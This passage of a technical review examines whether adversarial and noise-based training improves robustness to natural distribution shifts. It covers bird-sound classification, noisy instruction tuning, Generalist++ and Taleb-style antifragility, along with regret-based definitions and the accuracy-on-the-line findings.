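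The two penalties differ greatly in strength when there are many inputs. Suppose the loss has the same slope $g$ in each of $D$ components. Random changes of typical size $\epsilon$ largely cancel, and shift the loss by about $\epsilon g\sqrt{D}$. The attacker's changes all add up, and shift it by $\epsilon g D$. For the image above, the attack shifts the loss about 388 times as much. This helps explain why, as *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (Ortiz-Jiménez, Modas and colleagues, 2020) describes, most networks withstand random noise of very large variance, but virtually any image has a tiny adversarial change that alters the answer. A network trained on random noise can stay steep in a few directions that the noise rarely hits.

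The argument for transfer is that smoothness protects against any sufficiently small change to the input. Suppose the right answer scores 1 point higher than the next-best answer, and this gap can shrink by at most 0.1 points for each unit the input moves. Then no shift shorter than 10 units can change the model's answer, whatever caused the shift.

However, natural shifts such as fog often move an input much farther than such a bound covers. A small slope alone also doesn't make a model's answers more stable. Halving all of a model's outputs halves both its slopes and the top answer's lead, so the answer changes at the same distance as before. Smoothing can remove fine detail that separates similar classes, and a smooth function may still rely on a misleading feature such as the background. Whether smoothness helps on a given shift therefore depends on which directions the shift moves inputs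 in, and has to be tested by experiment.

### Bird songs in the field

*Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (Heinrich, Rauch and colleagues, 2025) provides one of the clearest positive results. It uses BirdSet, a benchmark with a large natural shift between training and testing. The training clips are focal recordings of a particular bird, usually isolated and clear. The test clips are five-second segments of soundscapes from stationary field microphones, with wind, varied equipment and several species singing at once. Seven test sets cover 21 to 132 species each.

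The team trained two networks that take spectrograms, images of how a sound's frequencies change over time. ConvNeXt is a standard convolutional network. AudioProtoPNet has the same body but classifies a clip by comparing parts of it with learned prototypes of each species' sound. The team trained each network in the ordinary way and with two forms of adversarial training. In the output-space form, the attack changes the spectrogram to maximize the classification loss. In the embedding-space form, it changes the spectrogram to turn the network's internal representation as far as possible from its original direction. Both forms used the one-step attack.

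The score is class mean average precision, which measures how well the model ranks clips that contain a species above clips that don't, averaged across species. A perfect score is 1.

| Test recordings | ConvNeXt, ordinary | ConvNeXt, embedding | ConvNeXt, output | AudioProtoPNet, ordinary | AudioProtoPNet, embedding | AudioProtoPNet, output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Basin | 0.25 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
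| Colombia and Costa Rica | 0.34 | 0.37 | 0.39 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.40 |
| Hawaii | 0.24 | 0.23 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.25 |
| High Sierra Nevada | 0.46 | 0.43 | 0.47 | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.50 |
| NIPS4Bplus (Europe) | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Sapsucker Woods (US) | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Sierra Nevada | 0.31 | 0.32 | 0.34 | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.35 |
| Mean | 0.38 | 0.39 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.41 | 0.42 |

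Output-space training raised the mean by 0.03 for ConvNeXt and 0.04 for AudioProtoPNet. The gain was largest in the noisy Amazon recordings and at Sapsucker Woods, and close to zero in Hawaii and Europe. Wind and overlapping songs are not adversarial perturbations, so this is the kind of transfer gain that the broader view predicts.

Heinrich and colleagues also report that gains tended to be larger where the shift was larger, with a rank correlation of 0.75 for the embedding-space form and 0.43 for the output-space form. Neither figure is strong evidence, because with only seven test sets a correlation has to reach about 0.79 to be significant at the 5 percent level.

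The size of the improvement also depends on the score used. Top-1 accuracy measures how often the species the model ranks first is in the clip. With output-space training, ConvNeXt's mean top-1 accuracy rose only from 0.56 to 0.57, and its accuracy in the High Sierra Nevada fell from 0.61 to 0.53. AudioProtoPNet's mean rose from 0.54 to 0.57.

The researchers did not tune the two kinds of training equally. They tried five attack strengths on an eighth set of field recordings, from Powdermill Nature Reserve, and chose 0.1. They ran no similar search for ordinary training and took its settings from earlier work with the same benchmark and models. The table shows the scores from the attack-strength search.

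| Network and attack | Ordinary | 0.001 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt, output | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 0.54 |
| ConvNeXt, embedding | 0.47 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.54 | 0.53 |
| AudioProtoPNet, output | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| AudioProtoPNet, embedding | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.57 | 0.56 |

With output-space training, ConvNeXt rose from 0.47 to 0.56 and AudioProtoPNet from 0.49 to 0.59 on the recordings the team used to choose the attack strength. Both gains are larger than any on the seven test sets, which give a fairer estimate. Even the test sets are not fully held out, because they involve the same kind of shift, from focal recordings to soundscapes, that the team used to tune the method.

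Still, the search cannot explain most of the gain at Powdermill, since even the worst-performing strength beat ordinary training by 0.06. The weakest attack, at a strength of 0.001, worked almost as well as the best one. It changes each spectrogram value by at most a thousandth of a standard deviation, and it is hard to see how such a small change could teach a network to cope with wind.

Other parts of the method may be responsible for the gain. Adversarial training also included a loss term that compares the network's outputs for the original and perturbed clips, and a worst-case perturbation of the network's weights. Heinrich and colleagues did not test these parts separately. Weight perturbation is still perturbation training, but if it produced the gain, the attacks on the spectrogram may have added little. The results under attack also suggest that the gain does not depend on resisting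 the attack. Under a stronger, ten-step version of the output-space attack at a strength of 0.05 or more, every model's robustness score fell below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1, including the models trained at a strength of 0.1.

Ordinary training already perturbed the inputs by mixing in background noise, masking parts of the spectrogram and blending clips together. The study therefore measures what adversarial training, which takes more computation per step, adds to standard augmentation. The team trained each model five times and kept the run with the lowest validation loss, but did not report how much the runs varied, so differences of 0.01 or 0.02 may be due to chance.

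### Instructions with the words shuffled

Language models offer a test of clean accuracy in a different kind of data. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, took four base models, two sizes each of Qwen-2.5 and Llama-3.1, and trained them to follow instructions on about 123,000 examples. They damaged some of the instructions in six ways:

- deleting stop words such as "the" and "of"
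- shuffling a quarter of the words
- deleting a quarter of the words
- replacing a quarter of the words with another model's guesses
- inserting extra guessed words
- misspelling a quarter of the words

The text that each instruction referred to and the correct response stayed the same. Separate training runs used noise in 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 percent of the instructions, with the noisy instructions split evenly among the six types. All runs used the same training settings.

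The table shows clean accuracy, meaning scores on unaltered test instructions. MMLU contains exam questions from 57 subjects, BBH contains 23 difficult reasoning tasks, and GSM8K contains school mathematics problems. On BBH and GSM8K, the models wrote out their reasoning before answering.

| Test | Model | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Qwen 7B | 74.3 | 74.4 | 74.4 | 74.3 | 74.3 |
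| MMLU | Llama 8B | 65.8 | 65.9 | 65.9 | 65.7 | 66.0 |
| MMLU | Qwen 72B | 85.8 | 85.7 | 85.7 | 85.8 | 85.8 |
| MMLU | Llama 70B | 78.1 | 77.9 | 78.0 | 78.0 | 78.6 |
| BBH | Qwen 7B | 66.8 | 66.7 | 67.0 | 67.4 | 66.6 |
| BBH | Llama 8B | 63.0 | 66.0 | 62.7 | 62.9 | 66.2 |
| BBH | Qwen 72B | 83.8 | 83.8 | 83.3 | 83.6 | 83.6 |
| BBH | Llama 70B | 81.8 | 81.4 | 81.2 | 81.5 | 81.7 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 7B | 80.6 | 81.1 | 80.6 | 80.5 | 80.0 |
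| GSM8K | Llama 8B | 58.4 | 58.5 | 58.2 | 57.4 | 58.4 |
| GSM8K | Qwen 72B | 90.0 | 89.9 | 89.9 | 90.3 | 90.2 |
| GSM8K | Llama 70B | 82.3 | 82.1 | 80.2 | 81.6 | 82.0 |

In eight of the twelve rows, training with at least one proportion of noisy instructions beat training on unaltered instructions. Unaltered instructions did best for Llama 70B on BBH and GSM8K, and tied for first in two rows for Qwen 72B. Alajrami and colleagues conclude that noise can sometimes improve performance even on clean instructions.

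The count of eight is weaker evidence than it looks, because each row has four scores with noise and only one with unaltered instructions. If noise made no difference and the five scores varied only by chance, each would be equally likely to be the highest, so a score with noise would come first 80 percent of the time, or in nine or ten rows out of twelve. Picking the best of four scores also exaggerates the gain. If each score varies by chance with a standard deviation of 0.5 points, the best of four will be about 0.5 points too high on average.

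The published scores show this effect. Averaged over eleven of the twelve rows, each of the four noisy proportions scored between 0.03 and 0.30 points below unaltered instructions. This average excludes Llama 8B on BBH, where the scores jump between about 63 and 66 with no pattern. Picking the best noisy proportion separately in each row turns these small losses into an average gain of 0.18 points. An experimenter could avoid this by choosing the proportion on separate validation data, or by also training the baseline four times and keeping its best run.

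The best evidence for a real gain on clean inputs comes from Llama 70B trained with noise in every instruction. Its MMLU score rose by 0.5 points with worked examples in the prompt and by 0.9 points without them. When it answered directly, it gained 0.8 points on BBH but lost 0.8 points on GSM8K.

Training with noise did improve results on noisy instructions. When every test instruction was damaged, the same model scored 72.8 percent on MMLU, compared with 71.4 percent after ordinary training. The test used the same six types of noise as training, so the gain shows protection against familiar noise rather than transfer.

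Alajrami and colleagues cite Bishop's result as a likely mechanism, but the derivation does not carry over directly because it concerns small continuous changes that leave the correct answer the same. Deleting a word is not such a change, and it can remove the word that defines the task. Another of their experiments suggests a simpler explanation for why noise did so little harm. When they trained Llama 8B on instructions with all the words shuffled, it scored about as well on clean tests as the model trained on intact instructions, or slightly better. The researchers suggest that the model may infer the task largely from the accompanying text, in which case damaging the instruction removes little that the model was using.

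### Better adversarial training on unseen corruptions

*Generalist++* (Wang, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tests adversarially trained image classifiers on corruptions absent from their training. Adversarial training usually lowers accuracy on unaltered images, and protection against one kind of attack transfers poorly to another. To address both problems, the paper trains several copies of a network separately. In the three-part version, one copy trains on ordinary images, one on attacks that limit the change to each pixel, and one on attacks that limit the overall change to the image. The method keeps a running average of the copies' weights and, later in training, periodically resets every copy to that average.

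The table compares this version with standard adversarial training. The corrupted images come from CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C, at the highest severity. All figures are percent correct.

| Dataset and network | Clean, standard | Clean, Generalist | Gain | Corrupted, standard | Corrupted, Generalist | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 84.32 | 88.03 | 3.71 | 75.20 | 77.76 | 2.56 |
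| CIFAR-10, WRN-32-10 | 87.32 | 89.66 | 2.34 | 74.83 | 79.64 | 4.81 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 60.10 | 62.68 | 2.58 | 41.44 | 49.07 | 7.63 |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-32-10 | 57.74 | 66.47 | 8.73 | 42.10 | 51.09 | 8.99 |

Generalist did better on corrupted images in all four cases. In the first, the gain was smaller than the gain on clean images, so the network may simply have become a better classifier. In the second and third, the gain on corrupted images was clearly larger than the gain on clean ones, and higher clean accuracy alone would not easily explain that.

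These figures cannot show that perturbations helped, because every method compared is a form of adversarial training. Wang and colleagues include no network trained only on ordinary images, so there is no baseline for calculating a transfer gain. The closest substitute is a comparison between two-part versions of their method. One combines two copies trained on different attacks, and the other replaces one of these with a copy trained on ordinary images. The version with the ordinary copy scored higher in all eight comparisons on unseen corruptions. Adding the second kind of attack back, as a third copy, improved the scores again, but by at most 0.6 points.

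## The case for systems that improve with each disturbance

Researchers usually test perturbation training by training a model and then measuring how the fixed model performs. Advocates of antifragility care more about what happens in use, where earlier disturbances should make a system better at handling later ones. They define antifragility in several ways, and a system can meet one definition but fail another.

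### Convex responses

Taleb (2011), in *Antifragility*, introduced the word by comparing parcels. The opposite of a parcel stamped "fragile", which needs careful handling, would be one stamped "please mishandle", whose contents tend to benefit from shocks. Most people say the opposite of "fragile" is "robust" or "resilient", but a robust parcel merely survives rough treatment. Jin and Lee also distinguish these two words, calling a system robust if it keeps its performance steady under known disturbances and resilient if it returns to its earlier state after a shock.

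Taleb's mathematical version concerns the shape of a response. For a grandmother, two hours at 70°F are safer than one hour at 0°F and another at 140°F, although the average temperature is the same. Her health is a concave function of temperature, and variation harms her. If the function were convex, variation would help. This is Jensen's inequality, which for a convex function $f$ and a varying input $X$ states that

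$$\mathbb{E}[f(X)] \ge f(\mathbb{E}[X])$$

Suppose one system is under a constant stress of 5 and another is under stress that alternates between 0 and 10. The average stress is 5 in both cases, but the average benefit depends on how the benefit responds to stress $x$. If the benefit is a convex function of $x$, the average benefit under alternating stress is at least as large as under constant stress, and for a concave function the inequality reverses.

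| Benefit from stress $x$ | Constant 5 | Alternating 0 and 10 | Gain from alternation |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x^2$ (convex) | 25 | (0 + 100) / 2 = 50 | +25 |
| $\sqrt{x}$ (concave) | 2.24 | (0 + 3.16) / 2 = 1.58 | −0.65 |

Taleb and West (2022), in *Working With Convex Responses*, write the last column as a formula, in which $\lambda$ is the size of the swing (here 5):

$$F(x,\lambda) = \frac{f(x+\lambda) + f(x-\lambda)}{2} - f(x)$$

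Taleb and West apply it to cancer treatment, where a doctor can give two equal doses or a high dose followed by a low one. A positive $F$ is good if $f$ measures a benefit, but a negative $F$ is good if $f$ measures a harm, such as tumour size. They also stress that the property holds only over a certain range. For example, continuous high pressure from a ventilator injures the lungs, while occasional spikes can reopen collapsed air sacs.

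Taleb and Douady (2012), in *Mathematical Definition, Mapping, and Detection of (Anti)Fragility*, start from the worst outcomes instead of the average. Let $p(x)$ be the probability density of an outcome $x$, $\Omega$ the centre of its distribution, and $B$ a threshold below $\Omega$ at which serious damage begins. They compare two quantities:

$$s^- = \int_{-\infty}^{\Omega} (\Omega - x)\,p(x)\,dx \qquad\qquad \xi = \int_{-\infty}^{B} (\Omega - x)\,p(x)\,dx$$

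The quantity $s^-$ measures how far outcomes fall below the centre, and $\xi$ counts only the falls that pass a threshold. Fragility is the derivative $\partial \xi / \partial s^-$, or how fast the serious losses grow as the general downward spread grows. Taleb and Douady prove that a response which is concave in the region of bad outcomes, and roughly straight elsewhere, makes the result more fragile than the source of stress. A coffee cup responds this way, since it survives thousands of small knocks but breaks at one large one.

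Antifragility is more than the opposite of fragility. It requires both a gain from volatility among good outcomes and a limit on fragility among bad ones, so Taleb and Douady say that no single number can measure it. A system that benefits from most shocks but is destroyed by one is not antifragile.

None of this involves learning. Suppose a hypothetical image classifier with fixed weights scores 85, 80, 70, 40 and 30 percent at the five severities of a corruption. Around severity 3, alternating between severities 2 and 4 gives an average of 60 percent instead of 70, so the classifier is locally fragile. Around severity 4, alternating between 3 and 5 gives 50 percent instead of 40, so the same classifier is locally antifragile by Taleb and West's formula. Yet it performs no differently on its hundredth encounter with the corruption than on its first, and every increase in severity lowers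 its accuracy. Jensen's inequality compares uneven stress with even stress of the same average, not with the absence of stress.

### Regret as a measure of adaptation

Jin brings in learning by borrowing from online learning, the study of algorithms that make a sequence of decisions as data arrive. In each round $t$ the learner chooses an action $a_t$, and then discovers a loss function $\ell_t$, which gives the cost of every possible action in that round. After $T$ rounds, its dynamic regret is

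$$R_T(u_{1:T}) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big[\ell_t(a_t) - \ell_t(u_t)\big]$$

The comparators $u_1, \dots, u_T$ are a sequence of alternative choices, such as the best action in each round. Static regret, the older measure, compares the learner with one fixed choice for all rounds. The textbook *Online Learning* (2019) notes that a guarantee on dynamic regret is strictly stronger, because a changing comparator can achieve a lower loss.

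Jin measures how unstable the environment is by how far the comparators move, which is called the path length:

$$V_T = \sum_{t=2}^{T} \rho(u_t, u_{t-1})$$

where $\rho$ is a distance. If the best setting for a heater stays at 20 degrees for a week, moves to 23 and then returns to 20, the path length is 6.

The definition also needs a limit on how often the target may move. Jin considers comparators that stay constant within each block of $K$ rounds and may change at the start of the next. With $K = 2$, the sequence has the form $\tilde u_1, \tilde u_1, \tilde u_2, \tilde u_2$ and so on. A system is order-$K$ antifragile if, for every such sequence, its dynamic regret grows more slowly than $T$ and satisfies

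$$R_T(u_{1:T}) = h(V_T)$$

where $h$ is never negative, never exceeds $V_T$, and is strictly concave. Each further unit of variability must therefore add less regret than the one before. A small $K$ makes the task harder because it leaves less time to learn between changes. At $K = 1$ the best action may change in every round, and Jin says that a system would need something like perfect prediction.

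This is demanding compared with a typical bound. Many algorithms have a regret of at most about $\sqrt{V_T T}$, ignoring constants. The table compares this with $\sqrt{V_T}$ over 10,000 rounds.

| | $V_T = 100$ | $V_T = 10{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|
| $\sqrt{V_T T}$ | 1,000 (0.1 per round) | 10,000 (1 per round) |
| $\sqrt{V_T}$ | 10 (0.001 per round) | 100 (0.01 per round) |

If losses lie between 0 and 1, regret cannot exceed 1 per round, so the usual bound guarantees nothing at the higher level of variability. The other bound still guarantees an average loss at most 0.01 above the comparator's.

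For a fixed $T$, both expressions are concave in $V_T$, but only $\sqrt{V_T}$ stays concave when $V_T$ and $T$ grow together, as they do in an environment that keeps changing. If the best choice moves by one unit every $K$ rounds, then $T$ is about $K V_T$, and $\sqrt{V_T T}$ becomes $\sqrt{K}\,V_T$, which is linear in $V_T$. Doubling the amount of change then doubles the regret, whereas with $\sqrt{V_T}$ it raises regret by only 41 percent.

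### What unpredictable change rules out

Known theorems say that no algorithm can achieve this in every environment. The proof idea is easiest to follow in a bandit problem, in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and sees only the reward from the one it picked. *Nonstationary Stochastic Multiarmed Bandits* (2021) explains the construction:

1. Divide the rounds into epochs of equal length.
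2. In each epoch, make one option slightly better than the rest, by a margin so small that the learner needs most of the epoch to detect it.
3. At the end of the epoch, move the advantage to another option by a rule that the learner does not know.
4. Add up the losses. What the learner found out in one epoch is of no use in the next, so it pays roughly the same price every time.

With two options and epochs of 200 rounds, the margin is 0.1. A learner that never found the better option would lose 20 per epoch, and by the theorem, any learner loses at least a fixed fraction of that in the worst case. Over 10,000 rounds this loss occurs 50 times, and the learner handles the fiftieth disturbance no better than the first.

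Besbes, Gur and Zeevi (2013), in *Non-stationary Stochastic Optimization*, prove a general limit for a related measure of variability, $V_T$, the total amount by which the loss functions change over $T$ rounds. If $V_T$ grows in proportion to $T$, no method can keep regret growing more slowly than $T$. If $V_T$ grows more slowly, the best achievable regret is of order $V_T^{\alpha} T^{1-\alpha}$, where $\alpha$ is 1/3 or 1/2 depending on the problem. Even a small, fixed amount of change raises regret. For convex losses with noisy feedback about their slope, regret over 10,000 rounds is of order 100 in a stable environment and about 464 when the total variation is 1.

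For path length, Zhang, Lu and Zhou (2018) prove a lower bound of order $\sqrt{T(1+V_T)}$ in *Adaptive Online Learning in Dynamic Environments* and give an algorithm that reaches it. The algorithm runs many copies of gradient descent in parallel, each with a step size suited to a different amount of change, and gives more weight to the copies that have recently done well. The usual bound is therefore the best possible in the worst case, and no method that must handle every possible sequence can achieve $\sqrt{V_T}$ alone.

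Jin accepts these theorems but disputes their relevance. The proofs rely on changes that nobody could predict, whereas real environments have structure, such as physical laws, recurring conditions or smooth movement. Zhang and colleagues obtain tighter bounds for a learner that has a model of how the best action moves, if the best action follows the model closely. Suppose, for example, that the best action moves one unit in the same direction each round. Its path length over 10,000 rounds is 9,999, but the tighter bound uses the distance between the best action and the model's predictions, which is zero if the model predicts this movement.

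Hidden conditions that recur are a better example of gaining from disturbance. Suppose a power grid has four patterns of demand, and a learner incurs 100 units of loss while mastering each one. If it can quickly recognize a pattern that returns, it loses almost nothing more, so its total loss stays near 400 whether the grid switches ten times or a thousand. Jin cites theoretical results of this kind, in which regret depends on the number of hidden states and not on the number of switches.

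However, structure makes antifragility possible only for disturbances that have that structure. Jin concedes that these methods fall short when new states keep appearing, and warns that assuming smooth or predictable change may exclude the "black swans", rare and severe surprises, that motivated the idea. The lower bounds also hold without a hostile opponent that reacts to the learner's moves. Besbes and colleagues drop that assumption because they consider it too harsh for most applications, and unpredictable changes alone are enough to produce their limits.

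### Fast and slow loops

Jin and Lee's definition shifts the focus from a single algorithm to the people who maintain it. Developers train a system on their own assumptions about the world, which may omit some events or underestimate their severity. The system can perform excellently under those assumptions and still fail when they are wrong.

Developers improve the system in two loops. In the fast loop, they adjust its policy, the rule it uses to choose actions, while keeping their assumptions about the environment fixed. In the slow loop, they revise those assumptions in response to new failures or attacks. For instance, a team might tune a delivery robot for dry floors and add wet floors to its simulator only after the robot has slipped.

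Write $\pi_{t,i}$ for the policy at step $i$ of the fast loop, after $t$ rounds of the slow one. Let $J_t(\pi)$ be the value that a policy achieves in a reference environment, either the real world or the best model of it that the developers could feasibly build, and let $\tilde\pi_t$ be the best policy there. The average gap during round $t$ is

$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big[J_t(\tilde\pi_t) - J_t(\pi_{t,i})\big]$$

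and regret is the average of these gaps so far:

$$\mathcal{R}(T) = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\Delta_t$$

The system is antifragile if its regret $\mathcal{R}(T)$ falls as $T$ grows, apart from random fluctuations, and fragile if it rises. If the robot's gap is 40 points in the first round, 25 in the second and 15 in the third, regret falls from 40 to 32.5 and then to 26.7.

Jin and Lee use this definition to argue against treating safety as something to prove once, before release. They give three reasons. First, environments change, so a system that passed its tests becomes a fixed target. New prompts that defeat a language model's safeguards, for example, often appear within days of an update. Second, developers have blind spots, and certifying a system as safe can hide these by making developers overconfident. Third, a system that meets no new challenges may lose abilities it once had or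 overfit to a narrow goal.

The first reason is the most secure. Jin and Lee support the second with a theorem that in any environment with at least three states and two steps, some false beliefs make a disastrous plan look best. They conclude that such failures are inevitable in complex systems, but the theorem proves only that they are possible, and it does not establish whether a particular team holds such beliefs. The third reason applies only to systems still being trained, since a model with fixed weights cannot lose an ability, although changes in the world may leave its abilities out of date.

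Taleb and Douady had made a different complaint about stress tests. Testing a single level of stress can miss the effects of slightly greater stress. They mention Dexia, a bank that fell into financial distress days after passing such a test. If a bank reports its losses for a 15 percent fall in the stock market, they would also ask for its losses at 10 and 20 percent. If losses increase more between 15 and 20 percent than between 10 and 15, they are accelerating. This check requires no learning or repetition, so it can fix part of the weakness in one-time tests without an antifragile system.

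### Testing the definitions

Under Jin's definition, regret can still rise with every disturbance. If $h = \sqrt{V_T}$, regret rises from 10 to 100 as variability rises from 100 to 10,000, while regret per unit of variability falls from 0.1 to 0.01. This property is valuable, but it only means that disturbance does less and less additional harm, and a system can have it without benefiting from disturbance.

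Regret fits Taleb's account because it is a harm, and a harm that is concave in variability is equivalent to a convex benefit. By Jensen's inequality, the learner therefore has lower average regret when variability differs between runs than when it is constant at the same average. For example, if regret is the square root of variability, a learner whose runs are split evenly between variabilities of 0 and 100 has an average regret of 5, compared with 7.07 if every run has a variability of 50. Its regret is still lowest when there is no variability at all.

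Regret can also be misleading because it is the difference between the learner's loss and that of the best possible choice. Suppose that in calm conditions the learner loses 3 points per round and the best choice loses 1. A disturbance then makes every option worse, so that the learner loses 10 and the best choice loses 9. Regret falls from 2 to 1 even though the learner's loss more than triples.

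An experimenter could repair the definition by running copies of one learner under different amounts of variability and then giving them all the same new disturbance. The learner has benefited if the copies exposed to more variability have both lower total loss and lower regret on that common test. Jin recommends exposing systems to several levels of stress in controlled experiments. The common final test would distinguish a learner that disturbance has improved from one that merely copes with it with little loss.

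Jin and Lee's definition has the opposite weakness, because regret can fall without any disturbance. Their reference environment can stay fixed. In a fixed environment with convex losses, as Zhang and colleagues note, the total regret of ordinary gradient descent grows no faster than about $\sqrt{T}$. Average regret per round is then at most about $1/\sqrt{T}$, which drops from 0.1 after 100 rounds to 0.01 after 10,000. Under the definition, a standard algorithm learning a task that never changes would count as antifragile. Jin and Lee do not intend this, since they criticize existing online learners for only limiting the damage from change.

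Because regret is a running average, it can also fall while the robot is getting worse. If the robot's gap is 40, 10, 15 and 20 points in four successive rounds, regret is 40, 25, 21.7 and 21.3. The gap grows after the second round, but regret keeps falling because the large first gap keeps the average above the later ones. Plotting the gap itself, $\Delta_t$, would show the decline.

The missing comparison is with a matched baseline, a twin robot that gets the same number of updates from undisturbed operation. Both would be tested on the same new disturbance. Suppose the disturbed robot's gap on that test shrinks from 40 to 15 points and the twin's from 40 to 12. The disturbed robot has improved, and its regret has fallen, but its gap is 3 points larger than ordinary practice would have left it.

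### Disturbing systems that must not fail

A system that needs disturbances to improve may need someone to cause them, which is hard to justify in a hospital or a power grid. Jin notes that deliberate stress may break safety regulations, and that the right amount is hard to determine because the system learns nothing from too little and is damaged by too much. Jin adds that a shock to one component can spread to others that nobody meant to test.

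Certification is a problem even if every disturbance is harmless. Delseny and colleagues limited their analysis of aircraft, trains and cars to models that finish learning before the system enters service, which they considered a reasonable first step. A model that changes after each disturbance falls outside that analysis, and the version in use would soon differ from the one engineers had checked.

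Jin and Lee reply that they do not propose reckless experiments or the removal of existing safeguards. Developers can create the disturbances in simulators, in digital twins (detailed virtual copies of real systems) or on isolated test networks. When a test requires real conditions, they can first release an update to a small group of users or use it for a non-critical task, and learn from near misses there. Jin adds that natural disturbances may already provide enough to learn from, which would reduce the need for artificial ones. Jin and Lee's reply is consistent with Taleb and Douady's condition that a system must limit its worst losses before it can gain from volatility.

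Training in a simulator answers the charge of recklessness but partly weakens the original promise. A simulator contains only the disturbances that its designers thought to include or that it can generate from their assumptions. Training there protects a system against real surprises only if what it learns transfers to other kinds of events, and on the narrow view of perturbation training, it doesn't. Real accidents aren't limited by the designers' assumptions, but they are rare in a well-run critical system, so a system that relies on them learns slowly. Jin and Lee acknowledge that feedback about catastrophic failures is sporadic and that attackers may adapt faster than the slow loop can. They describe designing methods that reliably shrink the gap as an open problem.

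## Whether gains on artificial perturbations carry over to natural shifts

Researchers call a shift natural when the test data are unmodified, such as photographs from another country or a new camera, and artificial or synthetic when someone has altered existing data, for example by blurring photographs. Most of the shifts a model encounters in use are natural. It is hard to measure whether gains on one kind carry over to the other, because a model that is generally better at its task tends to score higher on both.

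### Why accuracies fall on a line

In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, from nearest-neighbour classifiers to large neural networks. They plotted each model's accuracy on ordinary test data against its accuracy after a shift. For many shifts, the points fell almost exactly on one line, so models with similar ordinary accuracy also had similar accuracy after the shift.

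$R^2$ measures the fit and is 1 when every point lies on the line. It was 0.997 for classifiers of small photographs tested on a newly collected set of similar ones, 0.984 for satellite images from later years, and 0.990 for simulated fog. Changing a model's size, training time or amount of ordinary training data moved it along the line but not off it.

The points fall on a straight line only after Miller and colleagues rescale both accuracies with the probit function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. The function maps 50 percent to 0, about 84 percent to 1 and about 97.7 percent to 2.

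A simple model explains why a line might appear. Suppose the label $y$ is $+1$ or $-1$, and the input $x$ has $d$ components, with mean $y\mu$ and independent Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$. A linear classifier with weights $\theta$ answers with the sign of $\theta^{\top}x$, and its accuracy satisfies

$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}) = \frac{\theta^{\top}\mu}{\sigma\|\theta\|}$$

Now let the shift multiply the mean by $\alpha$, multiply the noise by $\gamma$, and move the mean by a distance $\beta$ in a random direction $\Delta$. The same classifier then has

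$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}') = \frac{\alpha\,\theta^{\top}\mu + \beta\,\theta^{\top}\Delta}{\gamma\sigma\|\theta\|} \approx \frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc})$$

The term with $\Delta$ nearly vanishes because, in a space with many dimensions, a random direction is almost perpendicular to any weights chosen independently of it. This leaves the same line, with slope $\alpha/\gamma$, for every classifier. With a slope of 0.7, a model that scores 80 percent on ordinary data drops to 72.2 percent after the shift, and one that scores 90 percent drops to 81.5 percent.

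The derivation also suggests that a model could leave the line if its training data contained information about $\Delta$, if an attacker who knew the weights chose $\Delta$, or if the noise changed the shape of the data's variation and not only its size. $R^2$ was only 0.44 when Miller and colleagues added equal, independent noise to every pixel, but it rose to 0.93 when they gave the noise the same pattern of variation as the images.

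In the theory, ridge regression, which penalizes the squared weights, can lift a linear classifier above the line when the shift adds equal noise to every component. Training with random noise adds the same penalty to a linear model with squared error, so noise training would also help against this kind of shift. It could not lift the classifier off the line if the shift only rescaled the variation already in the data.

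Under some natural shifts, accuracy on familiar data does not predict accuracy on the shifted data. When detecting tumours in tissue slides, models that scored 95 percent on slides from familiar hospitals scored from about 50 to 95 percent on slides from a new one. Strong data augmentation reduced that spread considerably but did not remove it.

### Effective and relative robustness

If ordinary accuracy predicts shifted accuracy, a higher score after a shift may only mean that the model has become a better classifier. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, therefore separate two quantities. Let $\text{acc}_1$ be accuracy on ordinary test data and $\text{acc}_2$ accuracy after the shift, and let $\beta(\cdot)$ now stand for the line fitted to models without any robustness training. The effective robustness of a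 model $f$ is

$$\rho(f) = \text{acc}_2(f) - \beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

Relative robustness compares a model $f'$ that received the robustness training with the model $f$ from which it derives:

$$\tau(f') = \text{acc}_2(f') - \text{acc}_2(f)$$

This is the same subtraction as the transfer gain, except that the definition does not require equal data, compute and tuning effort. The table gives an invented example with the slope of 0.7 used above.

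| Model | Ordinary accuracy | Accuracy after shift | Line predicts | Effective robustness | Relative robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 90 | 81.5 | 81.5 | 0 | – |
| A | 80 | 76.0 | 72.2 | +3.8 | −5.5 |
| B | 92 | 83.7 | 83.7 | 0 | +2.2 |

Model A loses less accuracy under the shift than an ordinary model with the same accuracy on unshifted data would, but it makes more mistakes than the baseline in both conditions. Model B is useful, but its gain under the shift is no larger than its higher accuracy on unshifted data predicts. Taori and colleagues say that a useful method should score above zero on both measures.

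### Two hundred models on unmodified photographs

Taori and colleagues applied these measures to 204 ImageNet classifiers in 213 test conditions. The classifiers included 78 with ordinary training, 86 with some robustness method (adversarial training, special augmentation or a modified architecture) and 30 trained on far more data. The artificial conditions included 38 image corruptions, repainted images and adversarial attacks. There were seven natural shifts, of three types:

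- Dataset shifts use photographs collected in a different way. They include ImageNetV2, a repeat of ImageNet's original collection procedure, and ObjectNet, which shows household objects in varied settings and from unusual angles.
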